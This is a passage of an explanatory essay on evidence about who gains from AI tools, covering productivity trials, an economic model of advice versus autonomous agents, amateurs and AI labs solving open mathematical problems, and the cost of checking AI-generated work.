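| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

With AI, the consultants worked faster and wrote better answers, but they were wrong more often. The introduction may have lowered their accuracy further, though the gap between 71% and 60% is small enough to be chance. A current model could probably solve this particular problem. But the consultants were specialists working in their own field, and many still could not tell that the model had misled them. The problem also looked no harder than the tasks on which AI helped, so they had no warning.

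The average gain for beginners therefore depends heavily on which tasks are tested. If the researchers had tested only the second kind, they would have concluded that AI harms consultants.

### Later studies disagree about who gains

Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, used data from more than 160,000 software developers. According to Cruces and colleagues, experienced developers made most of the productivity gains, and there was little evidence that early-career developers benefited. The study is far larger than any of the trials and covers real work, but it was not an experiment. If the experienced developers who take up AI are also the ambitious ones, some of their gain would have happened without it.

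Cruces and colleagues found the opposite in a randomised trial. Employers mostly hire people with similar qualifications, so trials inside firms can't show much about the effect of education. They therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina through online survey panels in late 2025. One group had completed less than half of a degree or other course after school, and the other more than half. Each person received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The trial randomised access to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

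Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 and the more educated group's by 0.834, so the gap shrank to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. In the chat records, both groups got a great deal of help, but the more educated people wrote more detailed requests and organised the work somewhat better, which may be why some of the gap remained.

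This is good evidence that AI can narrow gaps in general office work. It's weaker evidence about engineering, because the researchers deliberately chose a task that needed no specialist knowledge and took about 20 minutes. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well even when they put in little effort, so the model must have done much of the work. A person's education hardly matters on a task the model can nearly finish alone, but it might matter a great deal on a harder one.

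In other trials of AI assistants, stronger performers gained more. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment that offered AI business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya. On average the advice made no significant difference to revenue or profit, but owners who were already doing well gained and those who were doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, more able participants also gained more from AI.

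A third possibility is that skill in using AI matters more than expertise in the subject. In Anand and Idan's self-study experiment, 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, had three days to learn how language models work. Those who could use only the free version of ChatGPT averaged 56% in the final exam, and those who could use anything except a language model averaged 48%. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from ChatGPT. The students who gained most were good at asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining them, which Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence.

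If that held for working engineers, it would be encouraging for beginners, because people can probably learn to question a model faster than they can learn engineering. But the study is only modest evidence. Its measure of the competence is described inconsistently, as a self-rating in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. The exam was about language models, so students who already used them skilfully may have had an advantage that would not carry over to learning about concrete. Twenty students without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with nine who had it, which makes the comparison of scores less reliable.

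The most useful result for a firm may be that novices given ChatGPT and a one-off list of topics in a sensible order scored 45%, compared with 38% for those given only ChatGPT. Scores in the group with the list also varied less. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The gain from the list was only weakly significant, but it fits the BCG data science trial, where consultants did best when the instructions were most detailed.

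### METR's trials of experienced developers

METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, tested 16 experienced open-source developers on their own projects. The developers listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and METR (2026) puts the average gap between the perceived and actual effects at 40 percentage points.

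The most likely reason is that these developers knew their code extremely well. They learned little from the assistant but still had to explain the task and read its output. The trial was small but well designed, because each developer worked both with and without AI on tasks they would have done anyway.

METR began a second trial, with newer tools, in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, with more than 800 tasks between them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with the trial.

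| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A change of −18% means that a 100-minute task takes 82 minutes. The raw figures suggest that experienced developers went from losing time to saving it, but both later intervals include zero.

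The bigger problem is that many developers would no longer work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR forbade AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

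Suppose a developer has eight ten-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. Together, the tasks take 120 hours without AI and 76 + 4 = 80 hours with it, a saving of 33%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks to the trial, it will record a saving of 5%.

Becker and colleagues therefore think the figures are probably a lower bound, and call the data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. The time measurements had also become unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and nobody could say exactly how long either job had taken.

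In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers would change the result. Across all recorded tasks, AI saved about 6% of the time. It saved 12% where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% elsewhere. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best results in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. The true figure could be higher, because the method doesn't account for missing tasks with larger savings than any in the data, such as a 20-hour job that AI does in two. Still, nothing in the recorded tasks looks like a doubling of speed.

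### Results since then

Surveys give much larger figures. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and two times. The difference is reasonable, because AI encourages people to do quick tasks that are not very important. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken too long to be worth making.

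Even the lower figures are probably too high. METR reviewed seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Their estimates may be more accurate, or they may be overreacting to their own research.

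METR has since piloted a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned an AI model (trained it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

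This is the clearest sign so far that better models make technical people faster at a demanding job. It doesn't measure the gain over working without AI or compare beginners with experienced specialists. Making a program run faster also suits an agent unusually well, because timing the program shows immediately whether each attempt has worked. Experiments that set the tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs, a general criticism that *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also makes. Its result for better models, as the title indicates, is much less encouraging.

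Researchers may use the time that coding agents save them to start more projects. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which 400 social scientists, randomly chosen from a group who didn't yet use coding agents, got access to Claude Code for two months. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers. They were also more likely to use AI to clean data (34% against 25%) and to test whether their results held up under different assumptions (39% against 28%).

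A social science paper can easily take more than six months, so the extra projects may yet become papers. But they may also be ideas that weren't worth pursuing until starting them became easy.

The study also shows why the results of Daniotti and colleagues should be interpreted with care. Anthropic followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and an AI grader rated it more highly. But random assignment produced no such increase in papers, which suggests that productive researchers are quicker to adopt new tools. The two groups had agents for different lengths of time, so practice may also account for some of the difference.

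None of this evidence shows what a few elite specialists can do with the best tools. In a separate assessment of Anthropic's research, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (summarised in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### A model in which both sides are right

The economists Ide and Talamàs argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) that the studies disagree because some tested AI that only gives advice and others tested AI that can also do the work by itself. In their model, AI that only advises mainly helps the people who know least, and AI that can also work by itself mainly helps the people who know most.

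Every person in the model has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. Each project has a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Someone at 0.3 can solve 30% of problems alone, and someone at 0.9 can solve 90%. A project earns 1 if its problem is solved and 0 otherwise.

People who get stuck can pass the problem to someone who knows more. The model calls the first group workers and the second group solvers. Helping takes time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. If each request takes up a fraction *h* of a solver's working time, a solver can support this many workers of knowledge *z*:

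n(z) = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with *h* at one half and people spread evenly over all levels of knowledge. A worker at knowledge level 0.3 gets stuck 70% of the time and uses 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of a solver's time, so one solver can support just under three such workers.

Without AI, everyone below about 0.76 is a worker and everyone above is a solver. A solver at 0.9 advises three workers at just over 0.3, and together they solve 90% of their problems. After paying the workers, the solver keeps 1.14. A worker at 0.3 earns 0.50.

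Now suppose there is also an AI at 0.8 that can only give advice, with plenty of computing power to run it. It can't take on projects, so its spare time is worth nothing and its advice is free. The person at 0.3 starts a project, asks the AI about the problems that are too hard, and ends up solving 80% of all the problems. This person doesn't have to pay anyone else, so their pay rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The person at 0.9, who has lost those workers to the AI, becomes a worker who takes the hardest problems to somebody near 1, and earns 0.94 instead of 1.14.

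Suppose instead that the same AI can also work alone. It would solve 80% of problems by itself, so its time is now worth 0.80, and anyone who wants its advice has to pay for it. The person at 0.3 needs 0.35 of its time, which costs 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28, and keeps 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52, so nearly all of the gain from free advice is gone. In the full solution, a human who knows slightly more than the AI gives this advice, with almost exactly the same result.

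The top expert, at 1.0, can now use AI agents as workers. Each agent gets stuck 20% of the time and so needs 0.1 of the expert's time, which lets the expert supervise ten agents. Every project succeeds and each agent costs 0.80, so the expert keeps 10 × (1 − 0.80) = 2.00, up from 1.58.

Ten agents would bring in only 10 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 1.00 for the person at 0.9, who can solve just half of the problems the agents can't solve. Advising human workers would still bring in more, at 1.13. The table adds a weaker AI, at 0.425, which Ide and Talamàs also use as an example.

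| Person's knowledge | No AI | AI at 0.8, advice only | AI at 0.8, works alone | AI at 0.425, works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The figures match the paper's general results, but the group that counts as "the most knowledgeable" can be narrow. With an AI at 0.8 that works alone, a person at 0.9 does better than with one that only advises, but no better than with no AI. Only people above about 0.90 or below about 0.46 gain, and everyone in between loses. Someone at exactly 0.8, whom the AI can replace perfectly, drops from 0.89 to 0.80.

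The weaker AI hurts the person at 0.3 because it takes on routine work and draws the best solvers away to supervise it, which leaves human workers with less knowledgeable advisers. So an AI's effect on beginners depends on both how much it knows and whether it can work alone. Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI could count as weak in a rich country and strong in a poorer one, where fewer people have advanced knowledge. A cheap agent might then help junior engineers in one country and hurt them in another.

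Total output is always higher when the AI can work alone. A government that limited AI to giving advice would make pay more equal but the economy smaller.

### How well the model fits the evidence

The model fits the broad pattern well. The assistants in the customer-support, writing and Copilot studies only gave advice, and the weakest people gained most. Claude Code works by itself, and its expert users do better. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of American job advertisements that found postings for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT came out, while postings for senior roles rose. In their later slides, they ask researchers to consider an AI's autonomy when comparing experiments, which almost nobody had done.

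Some results don't fit. The Kenyan entrepreneurs' AI only gave advice, yet the stronger entrepreneurs gained and the weaker ones lost. The slides count the debating competition as a case of AI helping with routine work, which is doubtful because a debater with an AI assistant still has to make the arguments.

The model also can't produce the worst outcome in the BCG trial. In the model, an adviser either knows the answer or doesn't, and everyone can see how much everyone else knows. Real AI models give wrong answers that sound right. A beginner may accept bad advice that an expert would reject, so free advice could do harm where the model predicts the largest gains. This would explain the Kenyan result without appealing to autonomy. The BCG consultants show that experts accept bad advice too, but they may do so less often than beginners.

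The trials also measure what people produce, while the model predicts what they earn. In the model, before AI is available, a worker at 0.3 has help from a human solver at about 0.89 and so completes 89% of problems. With free advice from an AI at 0.8, the same worker completes only 80% but keeps all of the proceeds, so output per worker falls while pay rises. In a trial, where the control group often has no adviser, this worker would go from solving 30% of problems to 80%. That resembles the early results, but the comparison leaves out the experienced colleague whom the AI replaces.

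A different explanation is that the early tasks were short and self-contained, while the later evidence comes from people's own work. The Copilot developers wrote a standard piece of JavaScript, and the Argentine participants had everything they needed on the screen. METR's developers knew years of project history that no assistant had seen. On this view, experience matters most when the important information isn't written down, and it would matter just as much with an AI adviser as with an AI agent. This explains METR's first trial better than autonomy does, but it fits the customer-support results less well, because those workers were doing their real jobs.

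One person's gain can also create extra work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding agents increased the amount of code people wrote, but that the gains didn't fully carry through to the finished software. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. If junior developers write the extra code and senior ones review it, a trial that measures only each person's own tasks will include the juniors' gain but not the seniors' extra review work.

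The model's most important simplification is that it treats a person's knowledge as a single number. The structural engineer might be at 0.9 on foundations but 0.1 on programming. Trials within a single occupation compare people who know more or less about the same subject, so they can't show how much it is worth to be strong in one field and weak in another.

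## Have outsiders begun to do original research?

The trials so far gave people tasks with known answers, so they can't show whether outsiders can do original research. The clearest attempts are in mathematics, where a complete proof settles whether an answer is right.

Most of them involve the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones by August 2026. The problems suit amateurs because many can be stated briefly, and most come from number theory and related fields in which language models do well.

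### Liam Price and problem 1196

Liam Price lives in south-west England. According to the *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), he has no formal training in mathematics and had not yet attended university in May 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics at college and left, but that he says he can't verify the solutions he gets from models.

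In December 2025, Price and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, began giving batches of Erdős problems to ChatGPT. They found that it made little progress if they admitted that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their requests to make the problems sound easier. Price gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, believing that no human had solved it. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. On 4 January they solved problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

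Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but {2, 5, 10} is not. Erdős gave each set A a score by adding up one term for each number a in it, where ln is the natural logarithm:

f(A) = Σ 1 ÷ (a × ln a)

The set {2, 5, 9, 21} scores about 0.91. The set of all prime numbers scores about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher. Problem 1196 concerns sets in which every number is large. In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues guessed that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. The best previous result was Lichtman's proof that it falls to about 1.399 or lower.

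Price knew none of this when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on 13 April 2026. In a forum post quoted on Hacker News, he wrote that the model produced its solution in one attempt of about 80 minutes. Problem 851 had taken more than 20 follow-up requests and perhaps 15 to 20 hours.

In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the idea using a random walk. Each step divides the current number n by a factor q that is a power of a prime p. The probability of choosing q is ln p ÷ ln n. From 12, the walk can divide by 2, 3 or 4, which takes it to 6, 4 or 3 with probabilities 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. These add up to 1 because ln 2 + ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 12, and a similar sum works for every number.

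Each number on the walk divides the one before it, so a walk can include at most one member of a primitive set. Mathematicians can also run the walk in reverse, upwards from 1 for ever. It then visits a large number a with a probability very close to 1 ÷ (a × ln a), which is the amount a adds to the score. The score of a primitive set of large numbers is therefore almost the same as the chance that the walk visits a member of the set, so it cannot be much greater than 1.

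Earlier work had in effect used a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that the people who had tried the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*).

### What the specialists did, and what Price did

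Price could see only that the answer looked right. He sent it to Barreto, who realised that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was poor and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it. Barreto used software from Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

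A month later, Alexeev and colleagues had turned the idea into a general method. Price and Barreto are among the paper's eight authors, along with Lichtman and Tao. The paper gives a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem and proves two more conjectures, one of them another Erdős problem. Models helped with much of this too, and GPT-5.4 Pro proved that Erdős problem by itself. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs.

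Tao wondered whether luck explained the original result, since people were trying thousands of runs on Erdős problems and reporting mainly the successes. He asked people to repeat the run and promise to report any failures. The research consultancy Arb Research did ten runs, asking GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet. Eight of them produced a claimed proof, most in about an hour (discussion under Bloom, *Erdős Problem #1196*).

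So the model could solve this problem reliably, and almost anyone with the same subscription could have got the proof by asking. Price's contribution was to ask, and to know someone who could tell that the answer mattered. The way Price asked also mattered. Lichtman had been suggesting his own approach, a difficult optimisation over many dimensions, to contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with mixed results. Price gave the model only the problem, so it was free to take a different approach. Any specialist could have done the same, but this old problem was solved only when someone who didn't know the expected approach tried it.

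### Two other cases

Benjamin Grayzel was less of an outsider. He had majored in mathematics and government at Dartmouth College and was studying there for a master's in computer science. According to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem*, he chose Erdős problem 659 because he could understand it, few people seemed to have worked on it, and a solution would probably be easy to check.

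The problem asks for a set of points in the plane with unusually few different distances overall, but at least three different distances among any four points. Other mathematicians had already proposed a regular lattice of points, which would fail only if it contained one of six four-point shapes, such as a square. They had ruled out five of the shapes, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ruled out the sixth. Grayzel worked through the parts of the proof he could follow and took it to two Dartmouth professors, who confirmed it. Tao and other reviewers accepted that the last step was new but noted that the model may have drawn on earlier attempts.

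The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came from an insider. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone, so it never sends two different points to the same place.

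Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map the model found works on lists of three numbers. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point.

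Anyone can check those three points with a pocket calculator, and checking the determinant takes a short piece of algebra. According to Fortune, other people had verified the result by the next morning. Finding the map is much harder. Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that every term of the determinant except the constant has to cancel to zero. There can be up to 1,329 of these terms, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map.

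| Result | Who chose the problem | Who ran the model | Who recognised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 1196 | Price | Price | Barreto, then Lichtman and Tao |
| Erdős 659 | Grayzel | Grayzel | Grayzel in part, then two professors |
| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew | Alpöge | Alpöge, then anyone who did the algebra |

The outsiders did well at choosing a problem and running the model, but needed help to recognise the answer. The Jacobian result required the least expertise to confirm, so it is the one an amateur could most easily have got without help. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public, but the person who asked it the Jacobian question was a professional who knew the question was worth asking.

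### The laboratories overtake the amateurs

In early 2026, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models were solving more Erdős problems than AI companies were with their stronger internal models. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that this surprised him. But by one count in Scientific American, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding answers already in old papers.

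This changed on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem asks how many pairs among N points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than N. The model found arrangements that exceed his limit by building a lattice in many dimensions and projecting it onto the plane. In these arrangements, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as N raised to the power 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Devlin reports in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* that Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, increased the extra term in the exponent to 0.014. Specialists again strengthened and clarified a model's proof, but this time no amateur was involved.

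Models that the public could not use produced more results. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems cannot be solved much faster than with known methods. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious methods take time proportional to the square of the list's length, and the new one reduces the power from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. On 20 November, Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

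djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, gives a sense of the scale. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 fell in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which are often easy to check, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems.

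A count of solved problems shows how quickly well-known questions are being answered, but not whether more people are answering them. A professional mathematician at an AI company settled the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis, with a model that nobody outside the company could buy. Companies, their staff, or academics working from an internal model's proof settled the unit distance conjecture, 3SUM and the Jacobian conjecture. Among the best-known problems, then, AI has so far narrowed the group of people who succeed. Price and Grayzel solved less famous problems with public models.

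### When a company can try the whole list

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that almost every result came from one agent and one prompt. Price had used the same method on problem 1196, and OpenAI applied it to thousands of problems with a better model.

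The company has an economic advantage over amateurs. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. An amateur who could afford ten attempts could expect about one result, if the model were on sale. Other sweeps had lower success rates. In May, a Google DeepMind team solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, spending a few hundred dollars on each problem it tried. At $300 per attempt, each solution cost nearly $12,000. OpenAI put the cost of each of an earlier set of ten results below $2,000, but Willison points out that it didn't disclose how many attempts had failed.

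After a sweep like this, an outsider who picks a problem from a list and pastes it into a chatbot adds very little. Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) that the method now takes only a link to the problem, some words of encouragement and an hour or two of waiting. Anderson calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Some professionals have given up on such problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying.

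OpenAI's sweep left about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems unsolved, and amateurs can still try them again with each new public model. Price's many requests on problem 851 suggest that persistence may succeed where a single prompt failed. But the companies can repeat their own sweeps just as easily, and they will have each new model before the amateurs do. I expect the amateurs to be left mainly with problems that the companies don't think are worth the money.

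A better reply is that lists contain only questions that somebody has already written down, and that a solved problem still needs people who understand the solution. One example is Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade ago. In late 2025, he worked out part of problem 1102 without AI and defended his argument against Tao, who came to accept it. He now gives AI most of the credit for the ideas in his recent papers, but he works through, simplifies and generalises those ideas, and he considers his final proofs easier to read than ChatGPT's.

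This is real mathematical work, and it may matter more as the number of machine-made proofs grows. In his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers to lead to all sorts of new results, some of them practical, once the relevant mathematicians understand them. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a technique of his own in the solutions to two completely unrelated problems because he had spent years with it. Van Doorn has enough training to join in this kind of work, but Price does not on his own, and a stronger model wouldn't change that unless it also taught him.

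Aaronson mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding to AI models as well. If they became as good at explaining and applying new ideas as they are at proving theorems, van Doorn's contribution would shrink too.

### Outside mathematics

Many trained scientists are outsiders in a different sense, because they have to publish in English, which is not their first language. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal reviews them. They used a statistical test to detect when an author's abstracts began to look as if a language model had helped write them, then compared that author's output with that of similar researchers whose abstracts showed no such sign.

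The researchers who appeared to use AI went on to post more papers. Depending on the field, the increase was 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for authors at institutions in English-speaking countries whose names suggested they were native speakers. We would expect this pattern if language had been holding people back, although a name is a crude guide to how well somebody writes English.

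The size of the increase is less certain. Researchers who take up AI might have published more anyway, and the test detects only those whose writing shows AI use. Anthropic's randomised trial with social scientists found no increase in papers, but it gave them help with data and code rather than English, so it doesn't rule out a real gain from easier writing. More papers also don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex, polished prose had been a sign of a stronger paper, but among papers written with AI it was associated with a lower chance of publication.

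These authors already knew how to do research, so their gains support a narrower claim than Price's case does, namely that AI can remove a barrier that had little to do with scientific ability. People at institutions outside the English-speaking world seem to benefit most.

In experimental fields, it is hard to find an outsider's result as well documented as the proof of problem 1196. Somebody has to grow the cells or load the beam, and no program can check the outcome the way Lean checks a proof. In the eight-week biology trial, very few novices completed the core laboratory tasks, with or without models, even though the tasks were established procedures. Stronger models may give better instructions, but novices would still need a laboratory, and on some biological questions they would also run into the limits that companies place on their models.

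The structural engineer may be in a better position than any of these novices. Suppose the firm has recorded for years how its machine foundations move, and an agent helps compare the records with the design standard's predictions. A consistent error in the standard would be a new finding. The question isn't on any list of open problems, OpenAI doesn't have the data, and the engineer would probably notice if a sensor had come loose. Other engineers would still have to confirm the finding by measuring foundations of their own, since there would be no proof to check.

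## Who checks the work when producing it is cheap?

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of measuring another foundation to confirm the engineer's finding, or of paying a specialist for the hour it takes to read a calculation. When a draft costs a few cents, checking can make up almost the whole cost of a piece of work.

### What an accepted result costs

Suppose each attempt by a model costs *a*, a person's review of it costs *r*, and an attempt is right with probability *p*. If the reviewer rejects an attempt, the model starts again. The expected cost of one accepted result, C, is the cost of the first attempt and its review plus, with probability 1 − p, the cost of starting over:

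C = (a + r) + (1 − p) × C

which gives

C = (a + r) ÷ p

Suppose a review costs $20, which pays for about seven minutes of an Uber engineer's time or more than an hour from an engineer on $33,000 a year. If a 96-cent attempt, the bill for the foundation tool at the highest list prices, succeeds 80% of the time, an accepted result costs $20.96 ÷ 0.8, or about $26. If a cheaper model's 1.2-cent attempt succeeds 40% of the time, an accepted result costs $20.012 ÷ 0.4, or about $50. The cheaper model's result costs nearly twice as much, even though its tokens cost one-eightieth as much, because a person has to review 2.5 attempts on average instead of 1.25.

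If a computer does the reviewing for free, the same two results cost $1.20 and 3 cents. At these success rates, the cheap model costs less overall only if each review costs less than about 94 cents. Very cheap models therefore save money on work that a computer can check, but often cost more overall when a person has to read the work.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but the finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues suggest that failures cluster on particular problems. Claude Opus 5 got all three of its attempts right 77.1% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, each would have had a 91.7% chance of being right, and at least one of the three would have been right 99.9% of the time. The actual figure was 96.5%. On a problem where failures cluster, a user could pay for repeated attempts without ever getting a correct program, so a sensible reviewer gives up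 early and changes the request, the model or the method.

### When the user cannot review

The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A weaker reviewer sometimes accepts wrong work, which has an odd effect on the bill:

| Wrong attempts the reviewer catches | 96-cent attempts, 80% right | 1.2-cent attempts, 40% right |
|---|---|---|
| All | $26.20 per accepted result, none wrong | $50.03, none wrong |
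| Half | $23.29, 11% wrong | $28.59, 43% wrong |
| None | $20.96, 20% wrong | $20.01, 60% wrong |

Careless reviewers make results look cheaper because they send less work back. A manager who looked only at the cost per accepted result would conclude that they were the most efficient.

A user who can't review the results might as well save the $20 a review costs. Each result then costs 96 cents with a 20% chance of being wrong, or 1.2 cents with a 60% chance. With the more expensive model, skipping the review makes sense only if a wrong result would cost the user less than about $126. A mistake in a chart for a club newsletter would probably cost less than that, but a mistake in a foundation would cost more. The structural engineer who can't read code therefore has to pay a programmer for a review or find a check that needs no code, such as a hand calculation.

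Security flaws are especially hard for non-programmers to find this way, because the software usually still works for the person testing it. In 2025, an employee of Replit scanned 1,645 web apps that people had built with Lovable, a rival service that turns descriptions into software. Semafor reported that 170 of them, about 10%, let anyone read information about their users, including names, email addresses and financial details. These apps' pages fetched data straight from a database. The rules that should have limited each visitor to their own records were missing or too weak, but someone who logged in to their own app would still have seen what they expected.

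A competitor ran the scan, and today's models may well write better database rules. But the scan looked for only one kind of flaw, so the share of apps with some serious flaw was probably higher than 10%. In the survey in *From Prompting to Verification*, non-coders rated their code about as highly as professionals did, which suggests that the apps' owners would not have suspected a problem.

### The argument that checking becomes the bottleneck

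The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this problem to the whole economy. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In its simplest form, the cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is

c = w × t ÷ S

where w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is the feedback delay, the time it takes for an error to reveal itself. The delay is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay, even if reading the work takes minutes, because the checker is responsible for any error that is still hidden. An engineer can measure how a foundation vibrates on the day the machine starts up, but may wait years to learn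 whether the ground beneath it is settling.

An employer will use an agent for a task if the agent costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. Suppose an economy has ten tasks of equal size:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
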